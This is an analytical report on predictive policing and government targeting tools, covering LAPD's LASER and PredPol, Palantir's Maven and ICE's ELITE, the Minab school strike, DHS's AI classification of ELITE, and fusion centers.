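The inspector general's staff examined the program after activists from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union raised concerns at a hearing in July 2018. The staff visited eight areas and found that five chose some chronic offenders based on officers' informal suggestions, while two didn't use the points at all. The database held 637 people, 112 of them with a score of zero. Among those with a detailed score, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun arrest. Just over half of the police hours that the system recorded in the hotspots in 2018 came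 from parked, empty cars, partly because three of the hotspots contained police buildings. Violent crime fell 5 percent inside the hotspots that year and 4 percent outside them.

The same review gives less support to the charge that LASER subjected people to constant harassment. Most people on the list had few recorded contacts with police, and officers who went to check on someone usually failed to find them. The reviewers could tie only one complaint and one lower-level use of force to the program. This evidence is inconclusive because, for about half of the database entries, nobody could tell whether LASER had prompted the contact. About 84 percent of the active names were Black or Latino, almost the same as the share among people arrested for violent crimes. That comparison doesn't settle whether the list was biased, because arrests are themselves police decisions.

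The department had stopped issuing the lists in August 2018, but the public did not learn this until March 2019. That April, one day after police commissioners questioned whether the data programs worked, Chief Michel Moore and other leaders ended the rest of LASER. *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) quotes the department's spokesman: "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back." The police ended the program because they couldn't show that it worked or that they ran it by their own rules, and because local activists had pushed for someone to check. No court or law had forbidden it. The department kept Palantir's platform because it also used it for other work, including tracking its PredPol patrols.

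### PredPol and the earthquake model

PredPol forecasts where crime will happen, and it doesn't use information about individuals. Its military history is more tangled than Palantir's.

Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley* argues that PredPol's predictive policing software grew out of war research. In 2006 the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, both of the University of California, Los Angeles, won an Army Research Office grant. They and their colleagues modeled insurgent activity and civilian deaths in Iraq. By 2009 they were telling the military about algorithms they were developing with the Los Angeles police, and were comparing insurgents to gang members. Brantingham and George Mohler, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group, founded PredPol in 2012, and its contracts soon averaged more than $100,000.

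The researchers themselves describe nearly the opposite path, from crime to insurgency. In their final report to the Army, *Dynamic Models of Insurgent Activity* (2014), Bertozzi, Brantingham and Mohler wrote that their crime models were already in use in over 30 cities and that the project had extended those ideas to insurgents abroad. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, supported their work on crime hotspots, and the Navy then paid them to see if the model could shed light on insurgents, according to UC Irvine's *Fighting crime with math*. The Army paid for some of the mathematics, but there is little sign that soldiers used the tool before police did. It was dual-use research, with the same people working on crime and insurgency at the same time.

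The model itself came from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and a burglary raises the chance of another burglary on the same street. PredPol's method divides a city into boxes 150 meters on a side and estimates the rate of crime in each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime in the box, which happened at time tᵢ. Each term is largest just after the crime and then fades at a speed set by ω. Each crime is expected to lead to θ further crimes over time. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from a year of police reports and marks the 20 boxes with the highest rates for each 12-hour shift.

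The best evidence for PredPol is a trial described in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). On each of 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw decided whether officers got a map from the algorithm or one from the police's own crime analyst. The maps looked the same, and officers didn't know which they had. The algorithm predicted crime better than the analyst. When the researchers tested maps in the Southwest division without sending them to patrols, 4.7 percent of crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes and 2.1 percent in the analyst's. Random boxes would have contained about 1 percent.

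The trial's best-known result, a 7.4 percent reduction in crime, is much weaker. Because a random draw decided which days used the algorithm and which used analysts, crime on the two can be compared directly, and it was almost the same. The Foothill division, for instance, had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. The 7.4 percent comes from a regression, which found that crime was lower on algorithm days when officers spent more time in the boxes. But nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers on a busy day have less time to sit in a box, so high crime might have caused short patrols rather than the reverse. The link was about half as strong on analyst days, and the published figures imply that this gap could easily be chance.

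Five of the trial's seven authors held PredPol stock, which they disclosed, and a sixth was a Los Angeles police commander. These ties are a reason to want outside checks, though they don't make the trial wrong.

Officers in the trial spent about 20 minutes in a box at each stop, but visits in everyday policing were usually much shorter. The Los Angeles inspector general's office found that officers made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019, and 74 percent of them lasted less than a minute. Many were probably cars driving past. After eight years, the department could not say what effect PredPol had had on crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. Moore announced changes in October 2019 and told the police commission that the city still needed location-based strategies, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The department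 dropped PredPol in April 2020, and Moore cited budget pressure from the pandemic.

The Markup (2021) obtained PredPol's predictions for dozens of places and found that the software tended to predict more crime in neighborhoods with fewer White residents and in poorer areas. The deputy police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using the software, called it "policing bias-by-proxy". The company responds that its algorithm doesn't use data on race.

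That answer is true but incomplete, because the data depends on what gets reported and recorded. In 2016, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. It would have sent police mostly to Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates, as The Markup recounts. Police find drug crimes where they look for them. The problem should be smaller for car theft and break-ins, the crimes Los Angeles used PredPol for, because victims report them. More reported car thefts in a neighborhood may therefore reflect more actual thefts.

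The Markup returned to the subject in 2023 and found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. That rate isn't far from the one in PredPol's own trial, where the algorithm marked roughly 10,000 boxes and 81 crimes happened in them. Burglaries are rare in any one block on any one night, so even a good forecast is usually wrong about a particular box. The danger is that an officer treats everyone inside the box as a suspect.

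### What became of FERET

The Defense Department's Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET, ran from 1993 to 1997 with money from the department's counter-drug office. It paid university laboratories to develop face-matching methods and built a shared collection of 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people for testing those methods. Before that, each laboratory had used its own pictures, so nobody could say whose method was best.

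From the start, FERET's stated purpose was to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. Companies soon began selling the results. Viisage, a Massachusetts company that had licensed a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scanned the crowd on behalf of the police at the January 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida.

Those products worked badly outside controlled conditions, and the neural networks that began to replace them around 2014 used little of their technology. Facebook trained its network on about four million pictures of some four thousand people, far more than FERET had. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which took over the government's face-matching tests, found that the best software failed to find a matching mugshot in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and in 0.2 percent in 2018. FERET's main lasting contribution is the practice of public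 testing.

Police had been using Clearview AI's facial recognition service for several years before the company gave it to Ukraine's defense ministry in March 2022. Clearview had collected billions of photographs from websites and social media without the army's help, and it offered individual officers free trials. Some used the service without telling their chiefs. The Ukrainian ministry used it to identify dead Russian soldiers.

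### Drones that answer emergency calls

In a "drone as first responder" program, a police department keeps drones on rooftops or in weatherproof docks around the city. When someone calls 911, a remote pilot can launch one immediately, and officers on their way to the scene watch its video. The police in Chula Vista, California, started the first program in 2018.

The best-known supplier is Skydio. The US Army chose its drone for short-range reconnaissance in 2022, in a deal worth up to $99.8 million, and Skydio stopped selling to consumers the next year. Border agencies buy products with a more direct military past. Customs and Border Protection gave a $5.25 million contract in 2019 to AeroVironment, whose Puma drones are used by armies around the world. In 2023 it gave $1.8 million to Teal, an army contractor whose drones Ukraine has used against Russian forces.

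Skydio has more than 1,000 agency customers. One of them, the police department in the Minneapolis suburb of Brooklyn Park, has a contract worth $4.6 million. The count of federal waivers, more than 1,900 by early 2026, overstates the number of working drone first-responder programs, because a department can have a waiver without flying any drones.

Police also help sell the drones. Some officers test Skydio's drones, recommend them to other departments and appear in the company's promotional material, according to Responsible Statecraft, and some have helped Skydio seek federal waivers. A chief who wants advice on buying drones will probably ask another department, and that department may be helping to sell them.

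Drones do seem to arrive faster. Police in Chula Vista report that theirs usually reach a call within a few minutes, often before any officer, and that in about a quarter of cases the video showed there was no need to send a car. That saves money and means fewer tense encounters over a "man with a gun" who turns out to be holding something else. But the figures come from the department itself, and the comparison with patrol cars is uneven because police send drones to calls near a launch site in decent weather, while patrol cars go everywhere. The drone times also measure when a camera arrives, and a drone can't stop an assault. Arrival times don't show whether people who call 911 end up better off.

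Chula Vista publishes its drone flight records, so outsiders can examine how the flights affect privacy. In 2024, Wired reporters analyzed nearly 10,000 flights and found that about one in ten had no stated purpose and matched no relevant emergency call. Most flights were used as the police had said they would be, but each one carried a camera over the homes of people who hadn't called anyone.

On February 10, 2026, the Los Angeles police commission unanimously approved the donation for an expansion that will add dozens of drones, but several commissioners had similar concerns about the footage and other data, according to LAist's *LAPD approves $2.1 million expansion of drone first responder program* (2026).

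### Access controls and audit logs

Companies usually respond to worries about data with technical safeguards, such as access controls that limit which records each user can open and audit logs that record who searched for what. Palantir has sold itself this way from the beginning. Joe Lonsdale, one of its founders, wrote that the government's existing technology was backward and "not protecting civil liberties". The argument has some merit. A detective can look through paper files without leaving a record, and the inspector general in Los Angeles could count visits to PredPol boxes only because software had recorded them.

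The same review found that the records can be unreliable. Palantir and PredPol both logged the hours officers spent in PredPol boxes in 2018. Palantir recorded 3,877 hours for the Devonshire area, while PredPol recorded 901. For Harbor, Palantir recorded 9 hours and PredPol 373. Palantir's figure depended on officers remembering to enter a code when they arrived and when they left. These were patrol records, but search logs have the same weakness if officers can type any reason they like.

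Access controls also enforce only the rules that the customer chooses. In a July 2025 letter to Amnesty International about its ICE contracts, Palantir wrote that it was "not an oversight authority" over the government. That is a reasonable position for a contractor, but it means that the controls protect people much better from a rogue employee than from the agency's own policy, as critics rightly say. Their argument is weaker when they treat military origin as the main problem, because the department itself was responsible for the worst failures in LASER, which were vague rules and careless records.

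The most recent test of such promises is Flock, a license-plate reader company, although its cameras have no military past. Los Angeles police commissioners demanded an explanation after learning that federal authorities had accessed the company's data during deportation operations. Flock apologized for "inadvertent sharing" in several communities and said it could not always find the cause because of earlier limits in its logging, according to Briefly's *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*. Dozens of American cities have stopped using its cameras in the past year. In July 2026 the Los Angeles police said they would not renew their contract because of concerns about who owns the data. Less than a week later they were negotiating a new agreement with stronger privacy protections, Fortune (2026) reports.

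## How does a military-style targeting tool work in immigration enforcement?

Palantir sells targeting tools to the Pentagon and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A targeting tool is software that combines data to propose, rank or locate people or objects for action such as a strike or an arrest. The Pentagon has the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to choose bombing targets in the 2026 war with Iran. ICE has ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which shows deportation officers where people they may want to arrest probably live. The two tools work differently enough that describing ELITE as a domestic version of Maven could mislead.

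### Maven, from sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir soon took over as the main contractor. The project now includes several AI tools, and users see their results on one screen in the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

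Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road. The video goes into Maven along with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding its Maven system data from 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model finds the launcher and puts a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label and, if it looks right, selects the launcher as a target. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems, moving each detection between them by hand.

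Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

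When the war began, Maven also used Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over contract terms. A language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped Maven identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved considerably since then, but even a perfect detector only recognizes what an object looks like, and a building can look the same after its use has changed.

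### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, a California television station.

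Nearly every account agrees that the information about the site was out of date. The US military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

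People disagree about how much AI was to blame for the Iran school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the article, which summarizes that investigation and lists AI as one of several causes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed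 a human had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven could have recommended the site because the database listed it as a naval facility, and a person could have approved the strike after looking at the same entry. The remaining dispute is whether Maven's speed left people with less time or inclination to look at a recent photograph. The Pentagon's inquiry might settle this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and officials then extended the review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). The Pentagon had still not published them by October 23, EconoTimes reported.

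A human approver can catch this kind of mistake only by checking a source other than the record that produced the recommendation. An approver working from a list of home addresses has to do the same, because the list also goes out of date when people move.

### What an ICE officer sees in ELITE

Most of what is public about ELITE comes from a user guide that the news site 404 Media obtained. The site described the guide in *‘ELITE’* in January 2026 and published a retyped version later that month in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

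ELITE starts with addresses, including some from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles visa and citizenship applications, and some from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The guide also lists a source called CLEAR, probably the Thomson Reuters product of that name, which provides paid access to personal records. If so, ELITE uses commercially available data, meaning personal data that agencies buy from brokers instead of obtaining with a warrant. According to the guide, the system is "integrating new data sources".

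An officer can search by name, date of birth or Alien Number (the identification number the government gives immigrants), or look up as many as 50 people at once. The guide also describes a "Geospatial Lead Sourcing Tab", a map of people ICE may want to detain, which the officer can filter by criteria such as location or criminal record. The officer can then select people one at a time or draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it.

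Selecting a person opens a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, Alien Number and full address. It also shows which agency supplied the address, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 meant to indicate how likely the address is to be correct (the guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25). The officer builds a list, and a supervisor approves it before officers go out to make arrests. The guide reminds officers to do their "due diligence on each target to confirm removability prior to action", which means checking that the law allows ICE to deport the person.

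There is an exception for what the guide calls special operations, which are aimed at "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". Officers can filter the map to show only one group. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogs changes in federal immigration policy, notes that according to the guide, officers may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards during these operations. Special operations therefore deserve more attention than the ordinary workflow, because the usual checks matter less if leaders can have them switched off for the largest raids.

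In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, an article in The Intercept, Loftus (2026) reports that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone, according to five ICE officials in different regions. ICE had recently hired more than 12,000 people, and thousands of them started work before their background checks were complete. One of those officers told Loftus that ELITE was among the first apps new officers received, and that they could open it without full clearance.

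### The Woodburn raid

On October 30, 2025, ICE arrested a 45-year-old woman in Woodburn, Oregon, a town where many farmworkers live. She sued, and officers had to testify under oath about how they had found her. Court records identify her as M-J-M-A- and one of the officers as JB.

JB described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps" and said it pulled from "all kinds of sources" and showed how many people were in an area and how likely they were to be there. JB said officers wouldn't go to a house with a single pin and a 10 percent likelihood because "you're going to go to a more dense population". JB suggested that the team had used ELITE to generate leads for the Woodburn raid.

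The team waited in three unmarked SUVs outside an apartment complex, and one officer called the area "target rich" in a group text. Feng and Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, link that phrase to ELITE's map. JB instead explained that officers had run several license plates there and found vehicles whose owners had "either a criminal or immigration nexus". According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, testimony established that an immigration nexus could be any earlier dealing with immigration authorities, including by people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens.

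The officers then saw a man get into a white van. They ran the plate, found that the registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. They broke the driver's window and pulled M-J-M-A- out. One officer photographed her and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. The first search returned someone who looked similar, and the second returned a different person. Her lawyers say that officers arrested more than 30 other people in the same operation. An officer testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

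The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, ordered a halt to part of this on February 4, 2026, and gave detailed reasons on February 27. Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find agricultural workers, and cited testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate". Government lawyers said a January memo from ICE's acting director had fixed the problem by telling agents to record why each person was likely to escape, but Kasubhai doubted that officers were following it.

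According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the order bars officers in Oregon from making a civil immigration arrest without a warrant unless they first decide that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get one. The government appealed in April. The order does not restrict ELITE, and officers can still use the map to decide where to wait.

ELITE seems to have influenced where the team went, and a license plate check led them to the van. They used facial recognition only after they had detained the woman. None of these tools established who she was before the arrest. The evidence about ELITE comes from a few officers describing one kind of operation in one state, so it can't show how often ICE works this way.

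### What a confidence score can tell an officer

Having a score is better than having none, because without one an officer might treat a five-year-old address from a clinic the same way as one that somebody gave the government last month. According to the guide, the score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, both sensible factors. JB treated the score as a probability, but it may not be one. If it is, nine in ten addresses with a score of 90 should be right.

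Suppose ELITE lists 100 addresses, 40 with a score of 90 and 60 with a score of 50. If the scores are accurate, 4 addresses in the first group and 30 in the second are wrong. A supervisor who sends officers only to the first group reduces the number of wrong addresses they visit from 34 to 4, but also gives up 30 correct addresses, nearly half of the 66 on the list.

Whether to drop addresses that score 50 depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. If ICE goes to a wrong address, it wastes a trip, but armed officers can end up at the door of a family that has nothing to do with the case. If it drops a correct address, it misses an arrest. A team under orders to make eight arrests a day has good reason to keep those addresses.

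The map makes that incentive stronger. Continuing the invented example, suppose one person's address at a house has a score of 90, and ten people's addresses at an apartment complex have a score of 50 each. There is a 10 percent chance that the person listed at the house lives somewhere else. At the complex, officers can expect five of the ten people to live there, and if the errors are independent, the chance that none of them does is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). A team that wants arrests will therefore go to the complex, although each address there is less reliable. It can also expect about five of the ten addresses to belong to people it was not looking for.

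Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* explains that a judge would need specific evidence that a particular person was inside a particular home before issuing a search warrant, and a score alone would not be enough. In civil cases, ICE officers generally carry administrative warrants instead and make arrests on sidewalks, in parking lots and in the courtyards of apartment buildings, where the Constitution protects people less. So ICE can use the scores to decide where to wait without having to defend them in court.

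This arithmetic assumed accurate scores. If addresses with a score of 90 were right only 70 percent of the time, 12 of the 40 would be wrong instead of 4, and an officer could not tell from the screen. ICE could test the scores fairly easily by finding out who lives at a few hundred addresses and comparing the results with the scores. It already pays private investigators and skip tracers, who specialize in finding people who have moved, to verify addresses, so it may well have much of the data.

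No accuracy test of ELITE's scores is public. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), a legal analysis published in September, lists accuracy among the basic facts missing from the public record, along with the exact data sources, the human checks and the training officers receive. Apart from the testimony in Oregon that leads were generally not accurate, which isn't a measurement, there is almost no public evidence of ELITE's accuracy.

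### What ImmigrationOS adds

Palantir's $30 million no-bid contract of April 2025 was for a system called ImmigrationOS. Palantir is building it on top of Investigative Case Management, the case database that it has run for ICE since 2014. ICE's contract documents describe three functions:

- choosing people to arrest and deport, with priority for groups such as violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed a visa
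- tracking people who leave the country by their own choice, with "near real-time visibility"
- managing the logistics of a deportation from identification to removal

The function of finding and choosing people overlaps with ELITE. The other two functions follow a person through the whole process, whereas ELITE only gets an officer to an address. Palantir was due to deliver a prototype on September 25, 2025, and the contract runs until September 2027.

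The documents don't make clear whether ELITE is part of ImmigrationOS. An addendum to a Palantir contract, worth $29.9 million and starting in September 2025, calls for the company to "continue configuration and engineering services" for ELITE and some other ICE tools. Biometric Update describes ELITE as the layer that officers use in the field, with ImmigrationOS and the case database behind it, but this is partly inferred from procurement records. Homeland Security says ELITE started operating on June 7, 2025, more than three months before the ImmigrationOS prototype was due. ELITE therefore probably began as a separate tool, though ICE may have connected it to other systems since.

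Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that if only Palantir could do the work in time because of ICE's past purchases, then ICE's dependence on one vendor becomes the justification for skipping competitive bids. ICE would probably answer that its needs were urgent and that a new supplier would have had to learn a decade's worth of systems. To judge between those arguments, a court would need to know what ICE bought and whether that included ELITE.

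### How close ELITE is to Maven

The two tools line up fairly well when set side by side, except at the detection step.

| Step | Maven Smart System | ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Satellite and drone images, radar, signals, documents | Addresses and identity records from government agencies and probably a data broker |
| Detection | Computer vision labels objects in images | No detection of people; language models read addresses out of records |
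| Selection | Analyst selects a labeled object; software ranks the weapons that could hit it | Officer picks people singly, in bulk or by drawing an area on the map |
| Human check | Analyst validates the label; a user orders the strike | Supervisor approves the selections; officer confirms the person is deportable |
| Action | Strike | Arrest |

Maven's main task is detecting targets such as missile launchers, because nobody has a list of them all. ELITE doesn't need to detect the people it maps because the government already has records on them. It may use little AI in the strict sense. According to Homeland Security, its AI is limited to commercial language models that find addresses in documents such as rap sheets and warrants.

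Palantir makes both Maven and ELITE, and both run on its general products. Its documentation describes Maven as "powered by the Palantir Platform", and Homeland Security lists ELITE under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service". Both tools put scattered records on one map so that a user can move from viewing the records to acting on them without changing systems.

The claim that Palantir copied ELITE's workflow from Maven is only an inference, and no public document shows that the two share code written for the Pentagon. The dates also complicate the claim, since Palantir was running ICE's case system four years before Google left Maven, and Los Angeles police were already using Palantir to look up people in 2011. ICE paid for ELITE and used it first, so ELITE itself is not a military tool. The evidence for military and intelligence origins is much stronger for the platform underneath, which makes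 ELITE a case of a vendor reusing its core platform. Calling ELITE a copy of Maven gets the history wrong, but comparing the two still helps show where mistakes enter and who is supposed to catch them.

### How Homeland Security classified ELITE

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use technology, issued a memo in April 2025 to speed up the government's use of AI. The memo, M-25-21, sets stricter rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects in writing. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep humans in charge and give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. The memo also lists uses that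 agencies should presume to be high-impact, several of them in law enforcement, but an agency can decide that a particular tool on the list isn't high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, did this with ELITE. Agencies have to publish an inventory of the AI they use, and the department released its 2025 edition in January 2026. The entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (2025), puts ELITE in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". DHS gives these reasons:

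- ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format.
- Officers review and validate the outputs before they decide what to do.
- Enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation, so the outputs are not a principal basis for them.

DHS has a point about the language models. Copying an address from a scanned warrant into a database is clerical work, and the department expects the models to save officers time and give them better leads. A person's address also doesn't determine whether the government may deport them.

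The inventory entry covers only a small part of the tool officers use, omitting the map, the filters, the area-drawing feature and the confidence score. The user guide describes ELITE as "a targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". Feng and Stanley conclude that the inventory appears to understate the tool's scope and power significantly, and the Woodburn testimony supports this conclusion. If officers choose an apartment complex because the map shows many people there, ELITE's output is a principal basis for deciding whom an ICE team will encounter, even if an officer makes each arrest decision.

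The department's reasoning about human review would also exempt nearly all targeting tools, since they have a human approval step. By the same logic, Maven's nominations would not be a principal basis for a strike, because a human approves each one. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, so the Pentagon has no need to make that argument.

Because DHS has determined that ELITE is not high-impact, the memo doesn't require an accuracy test, impact assessment, monitoring plan or appeal process for it. ELITE's entry contains none of these. It gives a vendor and a start date and confirms that the system handles personal information. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the determination.

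The inventory's entries also make it hard to tell what an agency can do. DHS revised the inventory in the summer of 2025 and marked some programs "inactive". The American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, found that those programs' capabilities remained in larger platforms from companies such as Palantir and Clearview AI, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary. The 2025 edition also lists a new Palantir product that uses generative AI to summarize, sort and translate tips sent to ICE.

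### Privacy law and the Medicaid files

Other laws apply to ELITE even if the AI memo's strict terms don't. Loftus reports that DHS has not published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the department, told Loftus that ELITE had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues add that when agencies match their records in a formal program, federal law requires a written agreement, and people must get notice and a chance to correct the data before the government acts against them. There is no public sign of such an agreement or notice for ELITE, though it is unclear whether ELITE counts as a matching program.

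A lawsuit by more than 20 Democratic attorneys general over the sharing of Medicaid data gives some idea of how ICE handles such records. In December 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status, such as home addresses. In January, the officials sent far more, including a dataset covering millions of people, some of them in the country legally. ICE then passed the dataset to Palantir, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

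ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July, after officials mistakenly sent it to ICE a second time, a search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. An ICE section chief told the court it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every variation. Palantir told NPR that the data had been purged. There is no public evidence that the dataset reached ELITE, but ELITE uses health department addresses, so mistakes like this could put the wrong people on its map.

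### What the department and Palantir have said

Neither DHS nor Palantir answered 404 Media's questions about ELITE in January, or Loftus's in September. The department's fullest public defense is still the inventory entry. That January, reporters asked Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security secretary, why officers in Minneapolis were demanding proof of citizenship from people near their operations. She gave a more general answer: "In every situation we are doing targeted enforcement." She added that officers might ask people around a target who they were.

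Palantir's account of its ICE work comes mostly from internal material. In a company wiki that leaked in 2025, Palantir wrote that it believed the work was "intended to promote government efficiency, transparency, and accountability". Its chief executive has said that the company's tools make sure government agents "can see only what ought to be seen". In the blog post *Repression as a service*, Skinner (2026), a former federal technologist who is strongly critical of ELITE, quotes Palantir as warning that the tool is "not for mass prioritization of locations" where ICE might find many people to detain. The quotation is second-hand. It would be consistent with the department's account of a tool for finding particular people, but not with JB's account or with a map that lets an officer draw a line around a neighborhood.

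The advocacy group Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS for the contracts, training material and messages with Palantir that might settle the matter, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*. In February 2026, New York City's comptroller, whose pension funds own Palantir shares, asked the company's board to commission an independent assessment of the human rights risks of its DHS contracts.

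## What do fusion centers add?

Fusion centers let police use other agencies' records and, in some cases, federal intelligence. A police department mostly holds records about its own area, and the usefulness of software such as Gotham depends on the records an agency can load into it.

States began opening fusion centers in large numbers after September 11, 2001. A national commission concluded in 2004 that federal agencies had held separate pieces of information about the hijackers and never put them together. State police intelligence bureaus already did some of this combining of information. The argument for the new centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers*, was that pooling federal, state, local and private information would give a more accurate picture of threats. The number of centers grew from nine in 2003 to 78 by 2014, according to Brookings' *Fusion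 Centers*, and is now 80. They pass information on but do not investigate terrorism, which is the job of FBI-led task forces, as Police Chief Magazine's *Fusion Centers* points out.

### Who runs and pays for them

Police ran 76 percent of the centers in 2018, and 99 percent of the staff came from state and local agencies, according to DHS. A little under half of the staff were analysts. DHS also places officers from its Office of Intelligence and Analysis in the centers, and the FBI sends people too.

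State and local budgets and federal homeland security grants fund fusion centers. Joseph Mabin, a deputy police chief in Kansas City, Missouri, told a House committee that the federal grants helped set up the center there and still sustain it (*Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*, 2026). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, puts spending on the centers at more than $400 million a year.

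A fusion center's director usually answers to a police chief or a state official, and no federal official commands the center. Homeland Security officers who work there answer to their own department. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, argues that the department has given centers money, staff and access to federal intelligence without making sure they use these properly.

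Most centers soon ran short of terrorism to work on. In 2008, Milton Nenneman, a Sacramento police officer, surveyed California's centers for a master's thesis and found the threat "insufficient" to sustain them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fusion Centers Face “Insufficient” Terrorist Activity* (2008). By then many had taken on all crimes and all hazards. Local police often did not feel threatened by terrorism, according to a 2007 congressional study that Privacy SOS cites, so a center that worked on nothing else had little to offer them. The expansion continues. In July 2026, DHS and NACCHO's *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026) encouraged local health departments to work with the centers. (NACCHO is the association of those departments.)

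### How a report travels

In May 2012, police looking for a domestic violence suspect came to the home of Wiley Gill, a convert to Islam in Chico, California. An officer noticed a web page on Gill's computer with a title like "Games that fly under the radar". The officer wrote a suspicious activity report, a short account of behavior that might point to terrorism or another crime, and titled it "Suspicious Male Subject in Possession of Flight Simulator Game".

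A report like this goes to the regional fusion center, which in Gill's case was in Sacramento. Companies can also send reports, for instance when a security guard sees someone photographing a fuel tank. An analyst compares the report with a federal list of 16 kinds of behavior. Some are crimes, such as breaking into a restricted site, but others, such as taking photographs, are usually legal.

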